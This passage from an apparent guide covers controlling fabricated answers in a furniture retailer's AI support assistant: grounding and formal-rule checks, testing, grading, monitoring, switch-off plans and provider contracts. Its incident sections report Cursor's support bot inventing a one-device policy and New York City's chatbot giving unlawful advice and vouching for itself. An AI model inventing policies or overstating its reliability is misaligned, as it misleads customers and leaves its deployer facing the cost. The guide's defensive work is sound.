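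| Google | Support score, with citations for each sentence | 200 texts of 10,000 characters | 4,096 words and full stops |

### Checking a reply against formal rules

Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks compare a reply with a set of logical rules rather than with retrieved passages. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* describes the process. The retailer uploads its returns policy, and the software extracts variables and rules from it. One rule might be that a customer can return a sofa if and only if the retailer delivered it within the last 30 days and didn't make it to order. The retailer reviews these rules, tests them and publishes a fixed version. Language models then translate each conversation into premises, such as "delivered 42 days ago", and claims, such as "returnable". A logic program checks whether the claims follow from the premises and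 the rules.

The possible results, with the actions recommended in AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, would look like this for the retailer:

| Result | Example | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The reply refuses a return after 42 days | Send it |
| Invalid | The reply accepts a return after 42 days | Rewrite it, and block it if rewriting fails |
| Satisfiable | The reply accepts a return, but the delivery date is unknown | Add the missing condition or ask the customer |
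| Impossible | The customer gives two conflicting delivery dates | Ask which is right |
| Translation ambiguous | "I got it last month" could mean 10 days ago or 50 | Ask for the date |
| Too complex | The reply combines too many conditions to process | Split it up or send a fallback message |
| No translation | The reply is about cleaning oak | Send it without this check, or use another |

The "satisfiable" result can flag a reply that is true only under a condition the reply omits. An ordinary grounding check might pass that reply if the passage supports everything it does state.

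In *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), AWS promises "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow the rules. The guarantee applies to the logical check, but language models must first translate each reply into formal logic. AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* explains that when confidence in a translation falls below a threshold, the software reports the translation as ambiguous instead of giving a verdict. A mistranslation that scores above the threshold could still lead to a wrong verdict.

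A "valid" result also covers only what the variables capture. In AWS's example, a student who admits to a fake doctor's note may still get permission to hand in homework late if no variable records whether the note is genuine. Similarly, if a customer claims that the sofa arrived last week, the software can take that as a premise and approve the return. The retailer should include the delivery date from its order system with the question. It can't submit the date as a grounding source, because Automated Reasoning ignores text marked that way.

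Automated Reasoning checks never block anything themselves, so the retailer's software has to act on the result. They work only in American English and on complete replies, and they add a delay that grows with the number of variables. If the software requests a reply from Bedrock without marking the text for checking, the request succeeds but no check runs. The only sign is a usage count of zero in the response, so the software should look at that count every time.

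When a reply is rejected, AWS suggests telling the model which rule it broke and having it try again, with a limit of two to five retries. If every attempt fails, the guide's two options are to return the best attempt with a warning or to block it and send a fallback message. For refunds, the fallback message is the better choice for the retailer.

### How many sound answers a check blocks

The value of any check depends on how many answers are bad. Suppose the assistant gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them ungrounded, and the check catches 80% of the ungrounded answers but also flags 10% of the sound ones. It would then flag 40 ungrounded answers and 95 sound ones.

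| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrounded answers | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound answers | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

The ungrounded share of what customers see falls from 5% to about 1.2% (10 of 865). But only 40 of the 135 blocked answers, or 30%, deserved it. In general, if *b* is the share of ungrounded answers, *r* the share of them that the check catches and *f* the share of sound answers that it flags, then

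share of blocked answers that are ungrounded = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When ungrounded answers are rare, even a small false-alarm rate means that most flagged answers are sound, because there are so many more sound answers to flag. If the retailer's assistant declined the 800 open questions and answered the other 9,200, this check would send staff another 1,242 conversations a month, 874 of them needlessly.

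The check could still be worth using. If all the ungrounded answers are wrong, preventing 40 of them at $34 each saves $1,360, while 95 unnecessary hand-offs at $6 each cost $570. The check breaks even when about 2.2% of answers are ungrounded. A retailer with a cautious model and clean documents might fall below that rate and do better without the check on most questions. For refunds, where a wrong answer costs $196, the break-even rate is only about 0.4%, so the retailer could check every reply about refunds and skip the check for replies about varnish.

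Vendors publish little that would help with this calculation. When Amazon launched its check, it told VentureBeat that the check could filter more than 75% of hallucinations (*AWS makes Guardrails a standalone API as it updates Bedrock*). But a buyer can't tell whether the check is worth using without also knowing what share of sound answers it blocks. The current guides to the Amazon, Microsoft and Google checks give no error rates.

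An independent test of a different checker produced results close to the assumed figures. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) trained a detector on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with unsupported passages marked by people. On 2,700 test answers, the detector caught 740 of the 943 with unsupported content (78.5%) and wrongly flagged 176 of the 1,757 without any (10.0%).

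About 81% of the answers the detector flagged were bad, but that figure is high because more than a third of all the test answers were bad. At the retailer's assumed rate of 5%, about 29% of the flagged answers would be bad. A high advertised precision may therefore reflect a test set with many bad answers. The detector was also the best of five training runs, one of which failed, and it had trained on material similar to the test, so it would probably do worse on furniture policies.

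The researchers then used a second checker, a general model called Qwen-2.5-32B, to score individual claims in the flagged answers. Raising its threshold had this effect:

| Threshold | Unsupported claims caught | Other claims wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 79% | 19% |
| 0.50 | 86% | 27% |
| 0.90 | 91% | 39% |

Raising the setting from 0.10 to 0.90 caught 146 more unsupported claims but wrongly flagged 1,119 more sound ones, or 7.7 false alarms for each extra catch. The retailer breaks even at about 5.7 unnecessary hand-offs for each wrong answer prevented, so the stricter setting would lose money if whole replies followed this pattern. Checking each claim separately also makes a false alarm more likely in replies with several claims. If a reply has three sound claims, each with a 10% chance of being wrongly flagged, and the errors are independent, there is a 27% chance that at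 least one will be flagged. The checker may do better on ordinary replies, because these claims came from answers that the detector had already picked out.

### Asking twice

A deployer can also check for fabrication without consulting a source, by asking the model the same question twice and declining to answer if the two replies disagree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes such disagreement as a sign that the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

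Kalai and colleagues tried this on the SimpleQA questions, without documents. Subtracting each model's net score from its accuracy gives the share of questions it answered wrongly:

| Model | Wrong with one answer | Wrong when two answers had to agree |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 20% |

Errors fell by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy fell by 3 to 13 percentage points, because the check sometimes rejected correct answers. At the retailer's costs, the check would still be worthwhile. Even if the largest loss of accuracy had come with the smallest reduction in errors, it would have lost 1.3 correct answers for each wrong one it prevented.

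The method works best when there are many plausible wrong answers. Two random guesses at a birthday agree about once in 365 attempts. Return periods are different because only a few are common. Take the earlier model that, without the returns page, writes "60 days" half the time, "30 days" 40% of the time and "14 days" 10% of the time. Two independent answers agree with a probability of

0.5² + 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.42

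The assistant then declines 58% of questions, and wrong replies fall from 60% of all questions to 26%. But correct replies also fall, from 40% to 16%, so about 62% of the answers customers still see are wrong.

Asking the model twice can't catch an error it makes consistently, whether the error comes from training or from an outdated page used in both attempts. The method also requires a temperature above zero and doubles the cost of using the model, although the two requests can run at the same time.

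The software also has to recognise when two answers agree. "30 days" and "a month" can mean the same thing despite being different text, while two long replies can look alike but contradict each other on one number. For questions about return policy, the retailer can have the model put the return period in a separate field of its output schema and have the software compare only that field. The two-answer check suits questions that the retailer wants answered but no document covers, such as how to clean oak. When a document should contain the answer, a grounding check is more direct.

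### Repairing a reply instead of blocking it

When a check finds an unsupported claim, the software could remove or correct it before sending the answer. Microsoft offers automatic correction as a preview feature. In one of its examples, a customer asks for the current interest rate, the reply gives 5%, and the source gives 4.5% "as of July 2024". The corrected reply gives 4.5% but omits the date, so the customer can't tell that the rate may be out of date.

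Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair the 916 answers that their detector had flagged. They split each answer into claims and scored each claim against the source. They then deleted the claims that scored too low, replaced them with a sentence from the source, or had a model rewrite them. If a replacement or rewrite failed a further check, they fell back to a simpler repair or deleted the claim. Three other models judged whether each repaired answer still contained anything unsupported. The last three columns show how far the share of such answers fell, in percentage points:

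| Repair | Claims kept | Judged by Qwen | Judged by Llama | Judged by Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 62.0% | 39.2 | 26.1 | 4.3 |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 31.7 | 22.3 | 2.8 |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 28.4 | 20.9 | 1.5 |

Deleting claims left fewer faulty answers than rewriting them, according to all three judges' ratings. The measured benefit of repair varied widely by judge. For rewriting, it was 28.4, 20.9 or 1.5 points. Gemma rated nearly every answer as faulty before and after repair, including 97.7% of those that people had marked as clean, so its ratings could hardly show an improvement. The Qwen judge was the same model that had scored the claims for repair, which may have made its ratings of the results more favourable. A vendor that reports how much its correction feature reduces hallucination should therefore also report which model judged the answers and how often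 its ratings matched people's.

Even by Qwen's count, 65% of the rewritten answers still contained an unsupported claim. The repairs also changed 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean. Deletion removed an average of 2.7 claims from each clean answer it changed. Deleting enough text will make any answer look well grounded, but neither the judges nor the researchers measured whether the repaired answers were still useful.

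Some of the repairs made answers worse. In a restaurant description, the software replaced an unsupported claim about the atmosphere with a source sentence about the menu being "too scattered and overwhelming". In a news summary, deleting an unsupported arrest date also removed the correct length of the possible prison sentence, because both were in the same claim. A support reply about returns could similarly lose a condition such as "unless we made it to order".

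The retailer could allow deletion in long replies about furniture care, where a missing tip does little harm. For refunds and guarantees, it should withhold the whole reply and pass the question to a colleague. Before accepting a rewrite, the repair software looked for numbers, dates and names that did not appear in the source. This check is useful on its own, and ordinary code can run it on the numbers in every reply at almost no cost, provided that the source includes any deadlines that software has calculated.

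### Fixed answers and human approval

For the questions where a wrong answer costs most, the retailer can stop the model from writing the reply at all. The model only identifies what the customer is asking. Ordinary code then looks up the delivery date, adds 30 days and fills in a text that a person wrote and approved:

> We delivered your sofa on 3 March, so the return period ended on 2 April. If the sofa is damaged or faulty, you can choose "Report a fault" and a colleague will help you.

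The model can't invent a 90-day right here because it doesn't write the reply, but it can still choose the wrong text. A customer with a broken sofa leg might get the answer meant for one who dislikes the colour, which is why the fixed text mentions faults. If the model can't match a question to any approved text, the software should pass it to a colleague rather than send the nearest match. Someone also has to update the texts when the policy changes, since a fixed answer will otherwise repeat the old rule to every customer.

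Fixed answers suit questions with clear rules and reliable data. Requests for exceptions, disputed refunds and reports of injuries need a person. The assistant can draft a reply, but the software shouldn't send it until an employee with the authority to make any promises in it has approved it. AWS's *Managing Hallucinations and Guardrails* describes mandatory human review, together with stricter confidence thresholds, as a practical approach for healthcare, finance and legal services. A furniture shop can do the same for the few topics on which it could lose a significant amount of money. Approving 600 drafts a month at three minutes each would take 30 hours.

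Reviewers can miss errors too, particularly when errors are rare. After the grounding check in the assumed example, only about one draft in 87 would still be ungrounded, and an employee who has approved dozens of sound drafts in a row may stop opening the source. The review screen should show the relevant passage and the order data beside each draft, with the amounts and dates highlighted. The employee also needs enough time to compare the draft with both, and correcting or rejecting it should take no more effort than approving it.

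## Testing the configuration and monitoring it in use

The published error rates for models, retrieval systems and grounding checks were measured on other companies' questions and documents, so the retailer can't tell from them how its own combination will behave. It needs to test the combination on a few hundred questions before launch, then keep logs and carry out regular reviews once customers use the assistant.

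### Building the test set

The retailer should draw about half of its test questions at random from past emails and chats, remove names and addresses, and leave the spelling and grammar alone, because small differences in wording can change the answer. In the NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025), auditors asked the city's chatbot about "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" and got no useful answer. When they moved "5 year old" in front of "kid", they got a detailed one. For each question, an employee who knows the policies should write down the right answer and the passage that supports it before anyone sees the assistant's reply.

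A random sample of 200 questions would contain only about 16 that the retailer's documents don't answer. Staff therefore have to write more of these, along with other kinds of question that often lead to fabrication:

| Type | Example | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gap, document removed | Take the outlet terms out of a test copy of the index, then ask about returning an outlet sofa | Decline |
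| Knowledge gap, no such policy | Ask how large the student discount is | Decline |
| False premise | Ask how first-time buyers claim their 90-day return right | Give the 30-day rule without confirming the 90 days |
| Outdated policy | Quote last year's 60 days and ask to return a sofa after 42 | Give the current rule and the date the period ended |
| Contradiction | Add a help page to the test index that gives 14 days | Decline |

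For every knowledge-gap question, someone has to search all the documents to confirm that the answer is missing. If an old newsletter repeats the outlet terms, the assistant could find the rule there, and the test would count a supported answer as a fabrication.

Removing a document also allows a paired test. The retailer asks the same question with and without the outlet terms in the index, and the assistant passes only if it answers when they are there and declines when they aren't. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used pairs like this to test agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that always acts or always declines scores zero, and one that chooses at random can be expected to pass at most 25% of the pairs. The best of 17 models passed 59.5%. Some failures could be missed in a transcript, such as when an agent cancelled a flight and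 only then noticed that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. If the retailer's assistant can issue refunds, the test has to check its actions as well as its replies.

A model can draft the test questions, but staff should read each one. For RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues had several models write questions and kept only those that every model approved. An expert who checked a sample still rejected about 7% of the single-document questions and 12% of the multi-document ones. The models were also poor judges of their own work, approving on average 91% of their own single-document questions and 82% of those written by other models.

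The retailer should expect failures on its first attempt. *EnterpriseRAG* (Miao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test, built from the logs of working retrieval systems, with 227 cases in which the passages were on the right topic but didn't contain the answer. The best of 13 models, Claude Opus 4.5, declined to answer 42.7% of them, and the worst declined 6.6%. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

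### Scoring two configurations

Each reply gets one of four grades: correct, wrong, rightly declined or wrongly declined. An answer to a knowledge-gap question counts as wrong even if it is true. A reply also counts as wrong if it declines and then adds a guess, or if it leaves out a condition on a refund. Timeouts and other technical failures are counted separately.

Grading the reply as a whole matters. When Miao and colleagues gave models several requirements at once, such as a format, a citation rule and a rule for missing data, the best model met 83.8% of the individual requirements but met all of them in only 26.8% of its replies. A grader who gave partial credit would have missed most of the faulty replies.

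Suppose the retailer tests two configurations on 200 answerable questions from its records and 200 knowledge-gap questions. One has a short prompt and no checks, and the other has every control switched on.

| Result | Eager | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable: correct | 190 | 172 |
| Answerable: wrong | 6 | 2 |
| Answerable: wrongly declined | 4 | 26 |
| Knowledge gap: wrong | 100 | 10 |
| Knowledge gap: rightly declined | 100 | 190 |

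Half of the test questions are knowledge-gap questions, but only 8% of customers' questions are, so the retailer has to weight the results. Each answerable test question represents 46 of the 9,200 that customers ask in a month, and each knowledge-gap question represents 4 of the 800. The eager configuration would give 8,740 correct answers a month (190 × 46) and 676 wrong ones (6 × 46 + 100 × 4). The cautious one would give 7,912 correct answers and 132 wrong ones.

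The score is the number of correct answers minus *k* times the number of wrong ones, here per hundred questions:

| Penalty *k* | Eager | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.4 | 79.1 |
| 1 | 80.6 | 77.8 |
| 5.7 | 48.9 | 71.6 |
| 9 | 26.6 | 67.2 |

With no penalty, the score is ordinary accuracy, and the eager configuration scores eight points higher. At a penalty of 9, the retailer's ratio when hand-offs are free, it scores more than 40 points lower. The ranking changes at a penalty of about 1.5, well below the 5.7 that applies when a hand-off costs $2. Without the weighting, the ranking would have changed at about 0.2, and the test would have overstated the benefit of caution.

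This score excludes questions with false premises and questions about outdated policies because the retailer doesn't know how often customers ask them. The retailer should report those results separately until it can measure that frequency from its logs.

### What a sample can show

If the assistant makes no errors on 300 randomly chosen questions, its true error rate could still be about 1%. With an error rate of *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent questions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a rate of 1% and 300 questions, that is

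0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If one answer in a hundred were wrong, a test of 300 questions would still produce a perfect result about 5% of the time. A higher error rate would make a perfect result less likely, so 1% is the upper limit at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, the limit after a test of *n* questions with no errors is 3/*n*. For the retailer, a perfect result on 300 questions is compatible with 100 wrong answers a month, and lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 questions.

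The limit is much looser for rare topics. Suppose 600 of the 10,000 monthly questions concern refunds. A random sample of 300 would contain about 18 of them, and finding no errors in 18 questions is consistent with an error rate of up to 15%. A wrong answer to a refund question also costs $196. The retailer should write a separate test of 300 refund questions that covers made-to-order sofas, outlet items, late deliveries and every other exception in the policy. Staff can use this test to find errors, but not to estimate how often customers will encounter them, because the questions aren't a random sample of what customers ask.

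Asking 100 questions three times tells you less than asking 300 different questions, because a system usually does the same thing each time. When Do Rosario and colleagues repeated their questions, only about 1–3% of results changed from one round to the next. Repeats are still useful for finding the answers that change.

### Adding controls one at a time

The cautious configuration beats the eager one by about $13,500 a month at the retailer's costs, but that total doesn't show which control is responsible. To find out, the retailer should start with the eager configuration, pin the model version, and add one control at a time, asking the same 400 questions after each change:

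| Configuration | Correct | Wrong | Wrongly declined | Knowledge-gap questions answered | Change in monthly value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 190 | 6 | 4 | 100 | |
| Add instructions on when to decline | 186 | 4 | 10 | 29 | +$11,680 |
| Add a grounding check | 180 | 2 | 18 | 15 | +$3,376 |
| Add a minimum relevance score | 172 | 2 | 26 | 10 | −$1,528 |

The last column credits $34 for each wrong answer prevented and subtracts $6 for each correct answer lost. In the test, the minimum relevance score stops five more knowledge-gap answers, or 20 a month, which saves $680. But it also removes eight correct answers, or 368 a month, which costs $2,208. The retailer would do better without the minimum score, which a single test of the complete package would not have shown. Because the test counts of five and eight are so small, the retailer should repeat the comparison on new questions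 before deciding.

The order in which controls are added affects how useful each one appears, because two controls may catch the same errors. If the retailer had added the relevance score first, the score might have looked useful and the grounding check less so. Removing one control at a time from the full set shows what each adds when the others are working.

Deployers also need to break results down by type of question. Miao and colleagues compared prompts with and without explicit rules for handling evidence. With the rules, all 13 models recognised contradictory documents more often, but only two showed a clear change in how often they declined when the answer was missing. The researchers didn't assign the rules at random, so other differences between the prompts may have contributed. Still, a retailer that tested only contradictions could conclude that its new instructions had solved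 both problems.

After several rounds of adjustment, the configuration will suit these 400 questions better than it suits customers' questions in general. The retailer should keep a second set of questions that nobody uses for tuning and test the configuration on it once, just before launch.

### Using a model as grader

Four configurations, 400 questions and three repeats produce 4,800 replies, more than a support team can comfortably read. A model can grade most of them if each reply comes with the right answer and the supporting passage. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) shows why the grader needs this material. Zhou and Lin altered numbers or names in true statements and asked three small models whether each statement was factual. Without a reference, all three accepted the same false statement about 3 times as often for altered numbers, and 18 times as often for altered names, as they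 would have if their errors were independent. With a trusted reference, the three never all accepted the same false statement.

Using graders from several developers reduces the risk that a model favours text from its own family. It adds less independent evidence than the number of votes suggests. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, and compared them with the majority view of 100 people. The models tended to make the same mistakes. If *m* graders have an average correlation of φ between their errors, they are worth

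*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)φ)

independent votes. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391, which makes nine graders worth about 2.2 votes and three worth about 1.7. The panel was right on 72.0% of the items and its best member on 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Many of these items were ones on which people disagree, so checking a return period against a written answer should be easier. But the retailer gains little from a fourth or fifth grader and should spend the money on human checks.

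Grading should also be blind, as it was in Do Rosario and colleagues' study. They still found a bias when one of the three graders was unavailable for part of a run. The other two had tied on 12 grades, and all 12 changed once the missing votes came in. Ten of those changes favoured the researchers' own product. The retailer's software should therefore record a missing vote as missing and collect it later.

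Human graders then check a random sample of the model's grades. In EnterpriseRAG, the model grader agreed with experts on 88% of 150 replies, which leaves a gap larger than many of the differences that a deployer wants to measure. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes estimating the grader's two error rates from such a sample and correcting the score. If the grader passes a share *a* of good replies and a share *b* of bad ones, then

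true share of good replies = (share passed − *b*) / (*a* − *b*)

Suppose the grader passes 90% of all replies, and the human check shows that it passes 95% of good replies and 10% of bad ones. The corrected share of good replies is (0.90 − 0.10)/(0.95 − 0.10), or about 94%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that this correction becomes unstable when the human-checked sample is small. If the 95% came from 100 good replies, the true figure could be anywhere from 89% to 98%, which puts the corrected share between 91% and an impossible 101%. The retailer should check several hundred grades, or use the model only to sort replies and have staff grade everything about refunds.

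The grading software also needs testing. In trial runs, Do Rosario and colleagues found five faults in theirs. In one, the program for recognising refusals failed without warning, so the software would have counted every refusal as a wrong answer. Running the software on 20 replies whose correct grades are already known would expose a fault like that in minutes. Testing need not be expensive, since their full study, with about 16,000 requests to the systems and 33,000 graders' votes, cost less than $900.

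### Monitoring the live assistant

For each conversation, the retailer should log the question, the full prompt, the retrieved passages with their dates, any order data, the model version, the scores from the checks and the reply. The passages help staff tell whether the search missed the returns page or the model misread it. The full prompt shows whether the model received its instructions. Do Rosario and colleagues learned only from their logs, after their study had ended, that one system had never received its instruction on declining to answer. Logs of customers' messages contain personal data, so the retailer must also decide who can read them and when to delete them.

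Each month, staff should read a random sample of conversations, including those in which the assistant declined to answer, plus a larger share of those about refunds. Customers' ratings can't replace this. In July and August 2025, users asked New York City's chatbot more than 2,200 questions and rated 70 of the answers, 50 of them negatively. The city's technology office divided the negative ratings by all responses and got about 2.25%, while the NYC Comptroller divided them by the number of ratings and got 71%. Neither figure is the share of bad answers, because the first includes unrated answers as if users were satisfied with them, and the second covers only the 3% or so that users chose to rate.

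The office's accuracy figure had a similar problem. The office claimed that the chatbot was more than 95% accurate every week, but it had divided by a count of recorded prompts that was smaller than the number of questions asked. When the auditors used all the questions, the weekly figures for August 2025 fell to between 84.8% and 92.7%. The office's own analysis found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23 of 48 questions it should have answered, including who the mayor was. The August report listed no inconsistent replies, but when the auditors asked the same question about restaurant rubbish twice, the chatbot refused the first time and gave a detailed answer the second. A deployer should settle the definition of each measure before launch and have someone outside the project recalculate it from the logs.

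The share of questions the assistant declines can give an early warning, because software can count it without judging any answers. With the instructions and the grounding check in place, the retailer's assistant would decline about 1,570 questions a month, or 15.7%. On a day with 330 questions, the rate would nearly always stay between 10% and 22% if only chance were affecting it. A rate above that range may mean that the search has broken or that customers are asking about something new. A rate below it also needs checking, because the assistant may have started to answer questions it used to decline. An alert for each topic is more sensitive than one for the whole assistant, since a failure on refund questions would hardly change the overall rate.

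The retailer should rerun the test set whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the search settings, and before it switches to a new model version. When a document changes, staff have to update the test set before rerunning it. For example, if the return period drops to 14 days, the test set's old answers about returns become wrong, and if the retailer adds a page about island deliveries, a knowledge-gap question about them becomes answerable. Providers can also change the systems around a hosted model without notice, so a short weekly run of perhaps 50 fixed questions is worthwhile even when the retailer has changed nothing.

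### Correcting a false answer

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, Anysphere's AI programming tool, found that it logged them out when they switched between computers. Those who wrote to customer support got an email from "Sam", who said this was expected under a new login policy. The email, quoted by eWeek, called one device per subscription "a core security feature". Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that Sam was an AI system and no such policy existed. One user posted about the incident on Hacker News and Reddit, and others said they were cancelling their subscriptions.

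The company's co-founder Michael Truell apologised on Reddit and confirmed that customers could use several machines. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, which reproduces a report by The Register, the company refunded the user who had raised the issue and began labelling AI-written support emails. The logouts came from a software fault that appeared on slow connections, so the invented policy also did harm by presenting a fault as intended behaviour.

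Questions about a new fault are knowledge-gap questions, because the documents can't cover a problem that nobody has diagnosed, and the retailer can't write them into a test set in advance. It can prepare by setting up an alert for when several customers ask about the same unfamiliar thing within a day, and by adding a rule that the assistant never explains the cause of a fault unless a passage does. The retailer also needs to give customers an easy way to dispute an answer and reach a person.

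When an employee confirms that an answer was false, staff should first search the logs for every customer who received the same claim and write to them. A customer who had accepted the one-device rule without complaint might never have seen Cursor's public post on Reddit. Staff should then trace the cause, correct the document, prompt or setting, and add the question to the test set so that they will notice if a later change brings the error back.

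### Switching the assistant off

New York City launched its chatbot for business owners in autumn 2023, using Microsoft's AI service and information from more than 2,000 city web pages. In March 2024, reporters found that it was giving unlawful advice. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) lists answers stating that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash, and landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three practices are illegal in the city, though landlords may refuse vouchers in rare cases.

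The city kept the chatbot online and added a warning not to use its responses as legal or professional advice. The warning didn't change what the model wrote. When a reporter asked whether the bot was suitable for professional business advice, it answered yes. The city later improved some answers and appeared to restrict the questions the chatbot would take, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). The restriction may have replaced some false answers with unnecessary refusals, which would fit the 23 unanswered questions in the audit. Nobody has published a comparison of the two periods.

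In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and identified it as a possible budget cut. By 4 February the city had taken it down, 22 months after the first reports that it gave unlawful advice.

Before launch, the retailer should decide who can switch the assistant off and under what conditions. For example, one confirmed false promise about refunds could be enough to turn off refund answers while the assistant keeps answering questions about varnish. The switch has to work at weekends and without a software release, and it should send customers to a contact form or a staffed queue. If the whole assistant is off, the support team will face all 10,000 monthly questions instead of its usual fraction. The retailer needs a plan for that backlog, or managers will be reluctant to use the switch.

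## What the contract between provider and deployer says about false output

Even a well-tested assistant will occasionally make a false promise. Suppose the retailer's assistant tells 500 customers whose sofas arrived late that they can claim back the €80 delivery charge. The retailer offers no such refund, but it pays all 500 rather than argue with them, which costs €40,000. Under the large providers' standard terms, it will probably recover none of this from the provider.

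### The standard terms

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* took effect on 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' terms. The comparison below is between these terms and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement. An indemnity is one party's promise to pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other party.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
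| Promise about the service | None about quality | It will match its documentation in all material respects |
| Promise that output is accurate | None | None |
| Who must evaluate output | The customer, who also decides where human review is appropriate | The customer alone |
| Claims the provider pays for | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer pays for | Those related to its own or its users' inputs, or to certain forbidden uses | Those related to its application, its inputs and outputs, or a breach of the agreement |
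| Most that either side owes the other | Fees for the previous 12 months | Payments in the 12 months before the event |
| Exceptions to that cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, wilful misconduct, unpaid bills |

A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect on 1 January 2026. ConductAtlas reports that it keeps the 12-month cap and the intellectual-property indemnity, and still offers no warranty of accuracy. The promise about documentation is the most useful one in the table, so the retailer should check that the version it accepts also includes that promise.

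Google Cloud likewise describes its indemnities as protection against intellectual-property claims over the training data or the output. The covered services include Grounding with Google Search, which means that Google will defend customers accused of infringement, but the coverage doesn't guarantee that grounded answers are correct. Microsoft and Amazon announced similar indemnities for generated output in 2023, and both have long capped liability in their standard cloud agreements at about a year's payments.

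Even the intellectual-property cover has exclusions that can apply to a support assistant. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, customers lose it if they disabled or didn't use a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature, or combined the output with products from elsewhere. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's own inputs. If the retailer had copied a photographer's text into a product sheet without permission and the assistant repeated it, the retailer would have to defend itself against the photographer's claim.

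Buying the model through a cloud company doesn't remove these duties. Earlier Anthropic terms for Claude on Amazon Bedrock and on Google Cloud (2024) contain the same clause on evaluating output and warning users. The retailer may then have to read two contracts, one for the model and one for the cloud service that runs it.

### Uses that need a person or a disclosure

Providers also restrict what customers may do with a model. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, in a version effective from 12 November 2026, requires a qualified person to review certain advice, including advice to individuals about their legal rights, before it reaches the recipient. The recipient must also be told that AI produced the advice.

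Most questions to a furniture shop fall outside this rule. It exempts general explanations of the law and the application of fixed rules that require no judgement about the individual. Adding 30 days to a delivery date looks like applying a fixed rule. But a customer whose sofa leg breaks after 14 months might ask whether the law entitles them to a free repair. Applying the law to that sofa would probably count as legal advice, so the assistant should pass the question to someone qualified.

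Every consumer chatbot must also disclose that it is AI, at the start of each chat or in the product's interface. Cursor's AI support agent, which signed its emails to customers as "Sam", would break this rule if it ran on an Anthropic model without a disclosure.

According to ConductAtlas, Google bars automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in fields such as employment, healthcare and finance unless a human supervises them. ConductAtlas also records that in October 2026 Google extended its cloud restrictions to AI agents and changed its indemnification clause to include breaches that involve them. A retailer should therefore reread the terms before it lets its assistant issue refunds rather than just describe them.

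### Following the €40,000 through the clauses

The retailer can recover damages for breach of contract only if the provider broke a promise. Anthropic made no promise about accuracy. OpenAI made a promise about the service's documented behaviour, but its agreement expressly excludes the accuracy of the output. A false sentence about a delivery charge therefore breaches neither contract. Both providers would also argue that the retailer was responsible for evaluating the answers.

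The provider's indemnity doesn't help either. The 500 customers want €80 each, and none of them alleges that anyone infringed a copyright.

Indemnifying the provider could increase the retailer's loss. If one of the 500 sued OpenAI, OpenAI could ask the retailer to defend the case and pay the judgment, because the claim relates to the retailer's application. Anthropic's narrower indemnity covers claims related to inputs. The customer's question is an input, so Anthropic might try the same argument, but with less chance of success. Neither company caps indemnities, so the retailer could owe an unlimited amount for a false answer while the provider's liability for the same answer is capped at a year's fees.

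Even if the retailer finds a breach, both contracts exclude indirect and consequential losses. The retailer would argue that the refunds followed directly from the false answer, and the provider would reply that they followed from the retailer's decision to honour it. Anthropic's exclusion also explicitly covers lost revenue and goodwill, which makes it harder to recover money the retailer paid to keep customers happy.

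The last limit is the liability cap, which depends on what the customer has already paid. In the comparison of retrieval products by do Rosario and colleagues, OpenAI's system would have cost this retailer about $470 a month, or $5,640 a year. Even if a dollar were worth a euro, a cap of that amount would cover only 14% of the €40,000 loss. Google's cheaper system would have cost $18 a month, for a 12-month cap of $216. A new customer's cap would be even lower: if the false promises began after one month of service, OpenAI's would be about $470. A 12-month cap would cover the full loss only if the retailer spent more than €3,300 a month.

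Lawyers' fees could also easily exceed what the retailer wins on a claim worth a few thousand euros. If 45 days of informal talks fail, Anthropic requires disputes with European customers to go to a single arbitrator in Dublin, under Irish law. OpenAI also requires arbitration.

### Facts that would change the result

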